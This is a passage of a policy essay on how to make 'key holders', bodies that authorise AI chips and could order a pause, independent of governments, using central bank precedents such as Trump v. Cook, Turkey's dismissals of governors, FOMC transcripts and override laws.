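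To get closer to cause and effect, Bolhuis and his coauthors followed each economy after the announcement of a new governor and compared it with economies that had no recent political change. Short-term interest rates fell after political changes, while inflation and economic growth rose. Long-term inflation expectations also rose, by about 1 percentage point, but only when the new governor held unorthodox views. That last result is less secure than the others because the researchers used news from a governor's whole term to decide who was unorthodox, so a governor whose term went badly may have been more likely to be classed as unorthodox.

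*(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that appointments of governors did not become more independent as the laws grew stronger, an awkward result for anyone drafting a charter. The study covers 317 appointments in 57 countries from 1985 to 2020, scored using the governors' biographies, international press coverage and answers from 262 academic economists. Where central banks had gained the freedom to set monetary policy, reforms meant to shield governors were associated with appointees who were closer to the government.

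Inflation was 0.46 percentage points lower under governors who scored one standard deviation higher for independence, and the chance of a sovereign debt crisis was 4.1 points lower. Ioannidou and her coauthors warn that the governors may not have caused these differences, since governments may prefer to appoint allies when inflation and debts are already high. Investors apparently think the choice matters, because government bonds returned 0.12 percent more in the 11 days around the announcement of a more independent governor.

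Neither study covers key holders, but both suggest that strong protection against dismissal would make each appointment more valuable to the government that makes it. Developers would study the appointments as investors do. In the earlier example, the threat of a pause stopped working once developers put its chance below one third, and three friendly appointments in each key holder might be enough to convince them that the chance was that low. The countries in Ioannidou's study appointed fewer allies while they were joining the EU or borrowing from the IMF, presumably because outsiders were watching. Participating governments could watch one another if each had to publish its reasons for choosing a member.

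### Paying for a body that earns nothing

Central banks can usually fund themselves. The Federal Reserve's board sets its own budget and charges it twice a year to the 12 Reserve Banks, which earn interest on the bonds they hold. By law, this money does not count as appropriated funds. The Bank for International Settlements also funds itself, with income from banking services. A key holder would have nothing to sell except its signature, which it should not charge for.

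Nobody appears to have estimated what key holders would cost. Suppose the three together spent $200 million a year, mostly on inspectors and on the computing needed to process what the inspectors collect.

Yearly appropriations would keep the members answerable to elected legislatures, but would also give those legislatures an easy way to weaken them. A hostile legislature would probably not cut all the funding, because the chips would stop working if the key holder shut down. It would more likely fund the signing office and cut the budget for inspectors. The members would then keep signing every week because they would have no evidence of danger.

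**An endowment** would remove that threat. Providing $200 million a year at a 3 percent return after inflation would require a one-time payment of about $6.7 billion. The fund would have to avoid ordinary stock indexes, because AI companies make up a large share of them and a pause would reduce the members' own income. Government bonds would be safer. The main objection, which Katz and Miran make about the Fed, is that officials with guaranteed income and secure jobs can perform badly for years without consequences.

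**A levy on chips** could raise the money easily. Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) that the company took in $115.8 billion in one quarter, about 93 percent of it from data centers. A levy of 0.1 percent on that part would yield

*$115.8 billion × 0.93 × 0.001 ≈ $108 million*

a quarter, or about $431 million a year. Half that rate would cover the assumed budget. A levy on sales would miss companies such as Google that design AI chips for their own data centers, so it should probably apply to every chip that needs the permit, sold or not.

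A levy on chip sales would make the key holders depend on the industry they might have to stop. Their income would grow with sales and collapse in a pause, because few companies would buy chips that could not run. If sales fell by 90 percent, the levy would bring in about $11 million a quarter. Much of the money would also come from a single company, whose complaints about the rate or the inspectors would be hard to ignore.

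The US Office of Thrift Supervision shows the risk of funding a supervisor through fees from the companies it oversees. It relied on fees from savings banks, and the largest of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its income. A Senate investigation found that the office had been far too deferential to the bank, which collapsed in 2008. Congress later abolished the office. Savings banks could also switch to another supervisor and take their fees with them, which companies under a worldwide levy could not do.

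A reserve would remove the worst of the dependence. Buterin's pause would last up to two years, so the key holders would need $400 million before it began. At the 0.1 percent rate, they could save that in less than two years while paying their normal costs. The rate could then fall automatically to whatever the budget required. National tax authorities should collect the levy and pay it into a common fund, so that no member has to ask Nvidia for money.

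## Protecting members from dismissal

A cap on appointments does little good if a government can dismiss the members it did not choose. The Federal Reserve Act lets the president remove a governor "for cause" but does not explain what counts as cause or who decides. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before August 2025, so the courts had never had to decide what the phrase requires.

### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

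According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the attempt began on August 20, 2025, when William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than 30 minutes later, President Trump wrote on social media that she must resign. On August 25 he sent her a dismissal letter, writing that she "may have made false statements" on mortgage agreements and that her conduct showed at least gross negligence. Cook denies the accusation.

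She sued three days later, and on September 9 a district judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order, and on June 29, 2026, the Court refused by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, thought that accepting any one of the administration's three main arguments would let presidents dismiss governors at will.

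The administration argued first that courts may not review a president's reasons. Roberts agreed that, apart from impeachment, only the president can decide to dismiss a governor, but held that courts interpret the law that limits that decision. The administration had admitted that a court could step in if a president gave no cause, and a court cannot check that without deciding what counts as a cause.

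The two sides also disagreed about how serious a cause must be. The administration argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence was enough, but conceded that a policy disagreement was not. Cook wanted to limit cause to four grounds taken from other statutes: inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance and ineligibility. This would exclude private conduct before taking office. Roberts rejected both positions and called for a "substantial threshold". Courts should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's duties, and whether it shows that the governor is unfit or the president simply wants a more agreeable replacement. Without such a test, he wrote, any past misstep could serve as a pretext, and governors would have that in mind when they voted.

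Third, the administration argued that a dismissed governor must leave at once and could at most collect back pay later, even if the dismissal turned out to be illegal. Roberts replied that this would let a president keep a governor out for a very long time without a good reason. He held that courts may keep a governor in office during the lawsuit if she meets the usual conditions for a preliminary order, which include being likely to win.

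Cook won on a narrower point of procedure. In cases from 1901 and 1903, the Supreme Court had written that an official with a fixed term must get notice and a hearing before being dismissed. The majority concluded that Congress had this rule in mind when it passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913. Trump therefore had to give Cook an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The hearing need not resemble a trial and can be entirely in writing, but a social media post telling her to resign was not enough.

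The justices did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, or whether mortgage fraud before taking office would be sufficient cause to remove her. The record did not contain the mortgage documents. Roberts wrote in a footnote that Trump was free to try again to remove her. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, could not reconcile that footnote with the district judge's order, which barred Cook's removal on the grounds stated in the August letter, no matter how good a hearing she received. The majority read the order as blocking only that letter.

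The most worrying part of the case for a key holder may be how long it took. The ruling came 44 weeks after the dismissal letter, by which time a key holder's members would have decided on 44 permits. Even the first court order took 15 days, long enough for two signings. A charter should therefore let members keep voting, without needing a court order, until an outside tribunal has approved their dismissal. A corrupt member might then stay for months, but this seems acceptable because one member alone can neither make a finding nor block one.

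### The second attempt

Trump has since taken up the suggestion in the footnote. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported on October 9 that he had set up a committee to investigate her, and that his memo said she "shall" attend a hearing at the White House in early November. The White House calls the committee a committee of inquiry, the same name as the body President Taft used when he considered dismissing two customs appraisers. Roberts had mentioned that precedent in his opinion.

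The committee's three members all owe their positions to Trump. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) identifies them as Kevin Hassett, his top economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, whom he appointed to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They are to recommend whether there is cause to dismiss Cook. On November 3 officials warned her that the committee might draw "adverse inferences" if she did not attend. Two weeks later her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, released a letter saying she would not take part. He called the panel a façade for a decision already made and argued that Cook had a duty to the Federal Reserve not to join a proceeding that would undermine its independence. The hearing is now due on December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair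 Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

The committee may well satisfy the ruling's procedural requirements. Roberts required notice and a chance to respond, but not a neutral panel, and the final decision still belongs to Trump, who demanded Cook's resignation within half an hour of the accusation. If he dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether the alleged conduct is serious enough to justify dismissal, a question they avoided in June. Roberts described their review as deferential but said that judges need not be naive.

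Congress could reduce the uncertainty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out that Congress could list specific causes for removal in the act and set rules for the hearing. A charter for key holders could do both from the start. The causes might include taking bribes, leaking or trading on confidential evidence, holding a forbidden job and long incapacity. Governments should have to investigate a candidate's past before the appointment. After that, conduct from before the appointment should count as cause only if the candidate hid it.

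The charter should also prevent the country that accuses a member from judging the case. A panel of judges from other countries could hear it and make the final decision. Similarly, the European Union's highest court can review the dismissal of a national central bank's governor, as it did in Latvia's case.

### Why an American key holder would probably be less protected

Cook's victory would do little to protect the members of an American key holder, because of another case that the justices decided on the same day, about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC polices unfair business practices. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told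 them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices ruled that he could. Roberts, again writing for the majority, reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, that officials who use that power act on the president's behalf, and that voters can hold the president responsible for them only if the president can dismiss them. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the FTC commissioners' protection. Congress had relied on that decision when it created dozens of other agencies.

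Under the broad new test, an agency has executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Roberts found that the FTC does this by writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of commissions without cause.

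No court has considered chip permits, so applying the test to them is an inference. Suppose Congress created an American key holder and required private data centers to use chips that stop without its signature. Its members could argue that they don't write rules, impose fines or bring lawsuits, and that declining to sign is not an order. This argument would probably fail, because their refusal would shut down privately owned chips through a power that Congress had given them, which looks very much like executing a mandate against private parties.

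A dismissed member would probably also have to leave office while the lawsuit continued. The Congressional Research Service notes that the justices let the dismissals of Slaughter and of Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the National Labor Relations Board, take effect during their cases. In Wilcox's case, they wanted to avoid the disruption of repeatedly removing and reinstating officials. Cook could stay because she was likely to win, but after the FTC ruling, a member of a key-holding body would be unlikely to win.

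Even if all seven members favored a pause, the president could prevent the finding by dismissing three of them, though the other two key holders could still refuse to sign. Dismissing enough members to break the quorum would instead stop the chips. Someone who controlled one key holder's members could therefore cause a worldwide pause but do little to prevent one.

A charter could reduce this danger by letting a technical officer keep signing whenever the members lacked a quorum. The president could then disable the American key holder, but the other two holders could still call a pause.

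Congress might also give the president a key without meaning to. When the Supreme Court strikes down a protection against dismissal, it usually leaves the rest of the law in force. Legislators might vote for an American key holder because its members would be independent, and a court might then remove the protection but leave the key with members the president could dismiss. Congress would find it hard to pass a bill taking the key back. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed that a president would probably veto such a bill, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto.

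The act could provide that the American key lapses if a court strikes down the members' protection from dismissal. Engineers would have to design the chips in advance to run on the two remaining signatures, or the lapse would itself cause a pause.

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

Giving the American key to the Federal Reserve, whose governors are still protected from dismissal, might not get around the FTC ruling. In the Cook case, the majority placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept out of the president's control. But Roberts limited the exception in another footnote, writing that the Court was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers that are "attenuated from monetary policy".

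Chip permits seem very far from monetary policy. An AI disaster could bring down the financial system, but so could a war or a pandemic, and nobody would put the Federal Reserve in charge of those. Roberts did not explain what would happen if Congress gave the Federal Reserve power over chip permits anyway. Judges might strike down only the new power, or they might decide that governors who held it must be dismissible at will. In the second case, the attempt to protect the chip keys would have ended the central bank's independence. Even a small chance of that is a strong reason to keep the keys out of the Federal Reserve.

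The exception drew objections from opposite directions. Justice Clarence Thomas argued that the two early banks were corporations that had no governmental power and did not regulate other banks or officially set monetary policy. The modern board can impose fines, change the fees on debit card payments and ban people from working in banking. He also recalled that Paul Warburg, the chief architect of the Federal Reserve, took the German Reichsbank as his model and later said that the act had brought "a most radical change". Thomas would let the president dismiss governors at will. No other justice took this position, and the administration had not asked for it.

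Barrett wondered how history could support both an absolute rule for the FTC and an exception for the Federal Reserve. She also asked whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy, and whether any that aren't survive only because they are old. Like Justice Samuel Alito, she thought the Court should have decided much less so early in the case. Alito complained that the justices had halted the case in the lower courts for nine months and then ruled on an undeveloped record.

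Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in the FTC case with Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that the founders wanted to keep some government functions away from politics, but saw no reason why monetary policy should be the only one. She asked how closely an agency must resemble the early banks to qualify, and what happens when Congress adds functions those banks never had, such as the Federal Reserve's power to seek civil penalties of up to $1 million a day. Her approach would leave room for protecting a key holder from dismissal, but only three justices supported it.

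The critics' historical argument seems stronger. By Roberts's own account, the president appointed five of the Second Bank's 25 directors and could remove them. Private shareholders chose the other 20. The bank was independent because of who owned it, so its history gives little support for protecting a president's appointees from dismissal.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh gave a more practical reason for the exception. He warned that if the Court had left the Federal Reserve's status open, nobody would have known whether the president could dismiss several governors at once, and the uncertainty could have destabilized the world economy. A new key holder could not use this argument, because nobody would depend on the key holder yet.

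### What American law still allows

Congress can still set a commission's voting rules. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum, or a supermajority that includes someone from the minority party. A president who dismissed the minority's members would then have a commission that could not act. This discourages dismissals only when the president wants the commission to act. Under the finding mandate, a president who opposed a pause would welcome a commission that could not reach five votes.

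Congress could reverse the rule and require five votes to sign each permit. Dismissing three dissenters would then stop the chips until the Senate confirmed replacements, so a president who wanted permits would have to keep the dissenters. But three members could also cause a pause by mistake. At the error rate in the earlier voting example, using the reversed rule for all three key holders would raise the share of years with a needless pause from about 3 percent to about 98 percent. The reversed rule would also let a president stop the chips by dismissing only three people.

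A private regulator under government supervision could also hold the keys. One example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokerages pay for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and can review its penalties. Some proposals for regulating AI in 2026 used FINRA as a model. The president does not appoint FINRA's board and cannot dismiss it, so the FTC ruling would seem not to apply to a key holder of this kind.

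A private body holding the keys would be vulnerable through its supervisor, because American courts let private bodies regulate only if a government agency can overrule them. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA, a private regulator of brokerages, probably could not expel one of them, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had been able to review the decision. By the same reasoning, the key holder might have to submit every refusal to an agency before the current permit ran out. After the FTC ruling, the president could probably dismiss the heads of that agency. The president could therefore get the permit signed through the agency, even though the key holder's own members would keep their jobs.

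Protecting members from dismissal may be worth something, because a president would have to overrule them openly and could no longer quietly replace them beforehand. The dependence on fees is harder to accept, because a key holder that AI companies paid directly could become as deferential to them as the Office of Thrift Supervision was to Washington Mutual.

The FTC ruling also leaves room to protect the members of a body that holds no key. Roberts distinguished executive power from investigative and informative work that helps Congress write laws. Congress could therefore perhaps protect a group of American inspectors who examined AI companies and published findings, while bodies outside the United States held the keys. The inspectors would need access to company files, but a court might treat the power to demand them as executive. Congressional committees could subpoena the files for them,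 though a committee with a hostile majority might refuse.

The most promising route is probably an international body. Its members would hold office under a treaty rather than as American officials, so the president would have no power to dismiss them. He could still withhold American money, try to leave the treaty or stop enforcing the law that requires the hardware lock. Each of these would take longer than dismissing a member, and other governments would have warning. Neither of the two June rulings deals with such a body, and American companies would surely ask the courts whether foreigners may shut down their data centers.

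Congress is considering a less independent regulator for advanced AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares the three main federal proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at any time. The department may be a sensible place for an agency that tests models under the president's direction, but it would be a poor place for a chip authorization key, because Tucker's argument against letting the executive control the creation of money also applies to the key.

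### Pressure without a dismissal

Governments can also pressure officials without trying to dismiss them. In January 2026 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, disclosed that the Justice Department had served the bank with grand jury subpoenas and threatened a criminal indictment over his Senate testimony about renovating the bank's buildings. Powell said the real reason for the threat was that the Federal Reserve had set interest rates by its own judgment instead of following the president's preferences. Prosecutors dropped the investigation in April, shortly before his term as chair ended.

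The ruling in Cook's case would not have protected him, because there was no dismissal for a court to review. Even if an investigation never leads to a charge, it can damage a person's reputation and run up legal bills. It can also create grounds for a later dismissal. If a key holder's charter allowed a government to dismiss anyone facing criminal charges, the government's own prosecutors could bring charges to make a dismissal possible. Only a final conviction should be grounds for dismissal, preferably one that the panel of foreign judges had reviewed. The common fund should pay members' legal costs, at least until a conviction.

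Powell's best protection may have come from the Senate. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the committee that handles Federal Reserve nominations, announced that he would oppose any new nominee until the investigation was resolved. The White House wanted a new chair by May, and a long investigation could delay that.

Key holders could make this kind of retaliation automatic. For example, a government that prosecuted a sitting member over official work could lose its right to make new appointments until the case ended. The rule would occasionally punish a government for prosecuting a real crime, but it would only delay an appointment, and an alternate could fill the seat in the meantime.

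### Three dismissals in Turkey

Turkey's central bank ranked high for legal independence in Binder's data, yet President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three of its governors by decree in less than two years. The legal groundwork dates from July 2018, when Turkey moved to an executive presidency. Until then, the cabinet had appointed the governor for five years. New decrees let Erdoğan appoint the governor himself, shortened the term to four years and brought the governor under the general rules for senior presidential appointees.

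| Governor | Dismissed | Policy interest rate (%) | Latest annual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya | July 2019 | 24 | 15.7 |
| Murat Uysal | November 2020 | 10.25 | 11.9 |
| Naci Ağbal | March 2021 | 19 | 15.6 |

Erdoğan has long held that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe. Çetinkaya had kept the rate at 24 percent while inflation fell from a peak of about 25 percent in October 2018. After dismissing him, Erdoğan said the governor had not followed instructions to cut rates. Uysal, Çetinkaya's former deputy, cut the rate to 8.25 percent within ten months, but Erdoğan replaced him too when the currency fell sharply.

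Ağbal, a former finance minister, raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 percent in four months and lost his job two days after the last increase. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, held the rate at 19 percent until September 2021 and then cut it to 14 percent by December, when inflation reached 36 percent. Inflation peaked at about 85 percent in October 2022, and the bank cut the rate again that month, to 10.5 percent.

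Some of this inflation came from abroad, since energy prices rose nearly everywhere after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But British inflation, which peaked in the same month, was less than a seventh as high, so imported costs can hardly explain most of the difference. Turkey is only one country, and its president held an unusual theory of inflation. Even so, the interest rate fell quickly after Çetinkaya's dismissal, and Ağbal was dismissed within days of raising it, a sequence that is hard to explain without political control.

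Governments would have more chances to dismiss key holders over their decisions. Ağbal's committee met about once a month, while a pause would require key holders to refuse authorization every week. A government that could not prevent the first refusal might dismiss a few members before the second or third, and the remaining members would understand that they could be dismissed for refusing too.

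Turkey also shows that who can change a dismissal rule matters more than how the rule is worded. Çetinkaya took office in 2016, under the old system, but the decrees of 2018 applied to him too. A key holder's charter should require every participating government to approve any change to the dismissal rules, and changes should apply only to members who take office afterward.

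## Publishing decisions and providing for an override

When members are protected from dismissal, outsiders still need a way to tell whether they are doing their job. Central banks address this with publication rules. Elected governments may also want a way to overrule the members. A few countries provide an override, a legal power for elected authorities to do this by a set procedure.

### What central banks publish

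Before February 1994, the Federal Reserve did not announce changes in its interest rate target, so traders had to infer them from its dealings in the market. Central banks now publish far more, though their practices still differ. The table shows these practices as of 2025.

| | Federal Reserve | Bank of England | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Same day | Same day | Same day |
| Votes by name | Same day | Same day | Not published |
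| Minutes or summary | After three weeks | Same day | After four weeks, without names |
| Transcript | After about five years | After eight years, final session only | None |
| Forecasts | Four times a year | Four times a year | Four times a year |

The Bank of England's governor also has to write an open letter to the Chancellor, the finance minister, whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target. The letter explains why inflation missed the target, what the bank is doing about it and how long that should take. If inflation is still outside the range three months later, the governor has to write again. Mervyn King wrote the first letter in April 2007, after inflation reached 3.1 percent.

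The letter embarrasses the governor a little, but the Chancellor's public reply also puts the government on record. A Chancellor who has accepted a slow return to the target will find it harder to complain later that the bank is moving too slowly.

### How publication protects members and exposes them

Political pressure works best in private. Nixon pressured Arthur Burns in meetings and phone calls that the public learned about only later. Going public about the Justice Department's subpoenas helped Jerome Powell, but only because a senator with power over nominations was willing to act.

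Published votes can also make members easier to punish or reward. In July 2025 Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman dissented in favor of a rate cut that President Trump was demanding. Two governors had not dissented at the same meeting since 1993. They gave economic reasons, which weak employment figures supported two days later. But a president who is about to choose a new chair can also see how each governor voted.

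The ECB keeps votes secret partly so that governments cannot check whether their own country's governor voted for the national interest. In 2025, Australia's central bank compromised by starting to publish the vote count without the names.

### The transcripts that members thought were gone

An accident at the Federal Reserve let economists test how publication affects a committee. Staff had taped meetings of its rate-setting committee, the FOMC, since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff later erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts had survived in the archives. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and members could expect the same for future meetings.

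Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tested his prediction in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the 19 members who were serving when the news came out.

Economic theory predicts that people who care about their reputation will prepare more, because outsiders will see the quality of their work, but take fewer risks, because outsiders will also see their mistakes. Both effects should be stronger for newcomers, whose reputations are less settled. Hansen and his coauthors quote Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Reserve Bank, who said that a young president with a family to feed tends to oppose the governors more moderately.

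They therefore estimated how the effect of experience changed after 1993:

*yit = αi + δt + ηEit + φ(Tt × Eit) + εit*

Here *y* is some measure of how member *i* spoke at meeting *t*, and *E* is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve. *T* is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The terms *α* and *δ* control for each member's usual habits and for anything that affected everyone at a given meeting, such as a recession. The coefficient *φ* is the extra difference that a year of experience made once members expected publication.

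For *y*, they counted words, statements, questions and numbers. They also used a topic model, which is an algorithm that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. With it they measured how many subjects each member covered and how closely members followed their colleagues. To measure conformity, they took dissents that another economist had identified by reading the transcripts, found which topics tended to accompany dissent, and estimated how likely each speaker was to agree with Greenspan.

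The results differed between the two main parts of the meeting. In the first, members present views of the economy that they have had weeks to prepare. Newcomers began to cite more numbers there and to cover more topics. For numbers, *φ* was −0.21, so compared with before 1993, a member with 20 years' less experience than a veteran used about 4.2 more per meeting relative to the veteran. That is about half the earlier average of 8.3.

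In the second part of the meeting, members discuss what to do, and Greenspan opened it with his own proposal. Newcomers made fewer statements in this part, asked fewer questions, covered fewer topics and became less likely to disagree with him. The whole committee also became less conversational, as the average member made one fewer statement per meeting in this part, a drop of 16 percent, but spoke at greater length.

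Hansen and colleagues tested which effect mattered more by measuring influence roughly the way search engines rank web pages. A member scored highly if other members, especially influential ones, later took up the same topics. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, which suggests that better preparation outweighed their caution. The result doesn't show that interest rate decisions improved.

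The broad pattern is more convincing than any single number. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990 and found no consistent effect. But the estimated increase in newcomers' use of numbers was about as large with the false date as with the real date, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The finding on dissent was also no longer statistically significant when they used 70 topics instead of 40.

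Members may also have begun negotiating potentially embarrassing disagreements before the meeting, as Calomiris (2020) believes. He reports that Federal Reserve governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only 4 of them after 1993. Greenspan's dominance may explain part of the decline. But private deals among the governors cannot explain the transcript results, which became stronger when the study excluded the governors.

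Hansen and his coauthors recommend publishing prepared statements and keeping the free discussion private, as the Bank of England does. Key holders could also have every member write down a provisional finding before hearing the chair's view. A new member would then have to judge whether the danger was real without the safe option of agreeing with the chair.

### Four override laws

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom let the government overrule the central bank on monetary policy, under different conditions.

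| Country | When the government may act | What becomes public | Time limit | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it | The order | 28 days unless both houses approve it, three months at most | Apparently never |
| Australia | The treasurer and the bank's board cannot agree | The order and a statement from each side | None | Never |
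| Canada | A disagreement survives consultation | The directive | Whatever the directive specifies | Never |
| New Zealand, 2018 version | The minister advises it | The order | 12 months | Apparently never |

*Part II Monetary Policy* (1998) of the Bank of England Act gives the British override power to the Treasury, which must first consult the governor. This power has the strictest conditions of the four, and an order ends unless Parliament votes for it.

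Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* sets out the most detailed override procedure. The treasurer and the board must first try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the treasurer a written statement of its position. The governor-general, acting on the cabinet's advice, can then issue an order that sets the policy. The treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility for the policy. Within 15 sitting days, both houses of Parliament must receive the order, the government's explanation and the board's statement.

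An independent review of the bank recommended repealing this procedure in 2023, and the government put the repeal in its reform bill. But by late 2024 the government needed the votes of the Greens, who demanded that the power stay, as InvestorDaily reported. The same act now provides that members of the new Monetary Policy Board are not subject to direction from anyone, including the government, but it still sets out how the government can overrule them.

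Canada wrote its rule after a crisis. In 1961 the government wanted a more expansionary policy than James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, would support, and it objected to the size of his pension. It asked him to resign on May 30, and he refused. It then introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The bill passed the House of Commons but failed in the Senate, and Coyne resigned on July 13.

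In a statement that July, Coyne (1961) wrote that the government had the ultimate responsibility for monetary policy and that Parliament was supreme. He complained that the finance minister had kept him from appearing before the House of Commons. The government may have been partly right about his policy. Siklos (2010), in *Revisiting the Coyne Affair*, found the case against him "not proven" but identified a brief period when monetary policy was too tight.

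The *Bank of Canada Act* now requires regular consultation between the finance minister and the governor. If they still disagree, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, issue a written directive in specific terms and for a specified period. The government must publish it at once and lay it before Parliament within 15 days. No minister has ever issued one, according to the R Street Institute's *A Canadian Contrast*.

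In New Zealand, a government override changes the central bank's goal rather than its interest rate decision. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018* let the government issue an order replacing the bank's economic objectives for up to a year. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* forbids ministers from using a direction under the act to demand a particular result for a particular person.

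New Zealand's government has used a milder power. In March 2021 it issued a public order that replaced the Monetary Policy Committee's remit and set out a government policy of supporting more sustainable house prices. The order changed the committee's instructions but left the decisions to the committee.

### Why a power that nobody uses might help

A formal override gives officials an answer to private pressure. If a treasurer calls to demand a rate cut, the governor can invite the treasurer to order one publicly. A treasurer who declines has more or less accepted the bank's decision. The Bank of Canada has said that a directive would most likely lead the governor to resign, which gives the government another reason not to issue one. The Bank has also said that without a directive, the governor is entirely responsible for monetary policy.

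Witnesses made similar arguments when an Australian Senate committee considered the repeal. Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill* records that Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, expected repeal to make the bank less independent because ministers would pressure board members in private. Ian Macfarlane, a former governor of the bank, thought that a government without the procedure would rush through new legislation in a crisis. Coyne's case supports both arguments, since Canada's government tried to remove him because it had no legal way to change the policy.

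Gordon de Brouwer, a member of the review panel, disagreed. He pointed out that no government had used the power and that similar countries had nothing like it. He added that the power belonged to ministers, while Parliament could always change the law. He also thought it unhealthy to treat every dispute as a confrontation between the government and the bank. A Treasury official listed New Zealand among the countries without an override, apparently by mistake.

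No government has used these powers, but that is weaker evidence than it looks. The political damage may deter governments, or central banks may give way when a minister hints at an order. Either explanation fits Australia's history, in which governments considered using the power on some occasions and each time one side backed down or the two compromised (Desi Australia, 2025).

How much an override order hurts the government also depends on the country's politics. An order that would humiliate a Canadian finance minister might do no political harm to a leader like Erdoğan, because his party and much of the press would applaud it. An override protects independence only where a legislature, a free press or the voters would punish the government for using it.

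### The democratic objection

Voters cannot remove an independent board whose mistakes ruin them, as they could an elected government. Experts do make serious errors, sometimes nearly all of them at once, and the public suffers the consequences. This is a better objection to independent agencies than the common one that nobody elected them, which proves little by itself because nobody elects judges either.

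During the Depression, for example, Australia's treasurer, Ted Theodore, wanted to spend more to relieve unemployment. The head of the Commonwealth Bank, then the central bank, refused to lend the government the money, and the government had no way to overrule him. Many economists today would side with Theodore. The bank's board held a respectable view that was probably wrong, rather than being corrupt or lazy, but the unemployed had no vote on the decision.

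The usual defense of an independent central bank is that an elected parliament created its board, gave it a goal and can change the law. Voters may also prefer to be governed this way, just as a person may give the car keys to a friend before drinking. This defense works for a national central bank whose parliament is free to act. It also relies on elected officials being able to take the power back, so it supports having an override.

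An international key holder would find it harder to make the same reply. Most of the people affected by a pause would live in countries that had appointed none of the key holder's members, and no single parliament could amend its charter. Its decision would also be a choice about winners and losers, which Tucker would not leave to unelected officials.

Key holders, unlike central banks, can argue that a pause leaves the decision open to future voters, while signing the permits could take it away from them if an AI catastrophe would be irreversible. But this assumes that the danger is real, which is what the public and the members would be arguing about. The argument justifies letting experts stop the chips briefly while others examine the evidence, though it is a much weaker justification for a two-year pause that elected governments oppose.

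### A disclosure schedule for key holders

Central banks must announce their decisions, but a key holder's decision would be visible without an announcement because the chips would either run or stop. A public record of the signatures would show which holder had refused. The reasons would be harder to publish because they might include details of a dangerous model or a security flaw. No one appears to have drafted publication rules for this situation, so the schedule below is only a suggestion.

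| When | What each key holder publishes |
|---|---|
| At once | Its decision, the vote count and a digital fingerprint of the evidence file |
| Within three days | Its reasons, any dissenting opinion and a description of what it is withholding |
| Within a month | Members' contacts with governments and companies, including any threats |
| After a year | The evidence, and each member's written finding by name |

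The fingerprint would be a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. Changing even one character of the file would change the code, but nobody could reconstruct the file from it. When the evidence came out, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the members had not changed the file afterward to strengthen their case. The hash would not show whether the evidence was true or whether the members had left something out of the file.

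The reasons have to appear within three days because the members vote again after seven. That would give companies and outside researchers a few days to point out errors, so a refusal based on a misread log file might last only a week.

Delaying publication of the names would make it harder to threaten individual members during a pause. Members would still care about their reputations, since FOMC members changed their behavior even when publication was five years away. A unanimous vote would reveal every member's position immediately, but no member would stand out.

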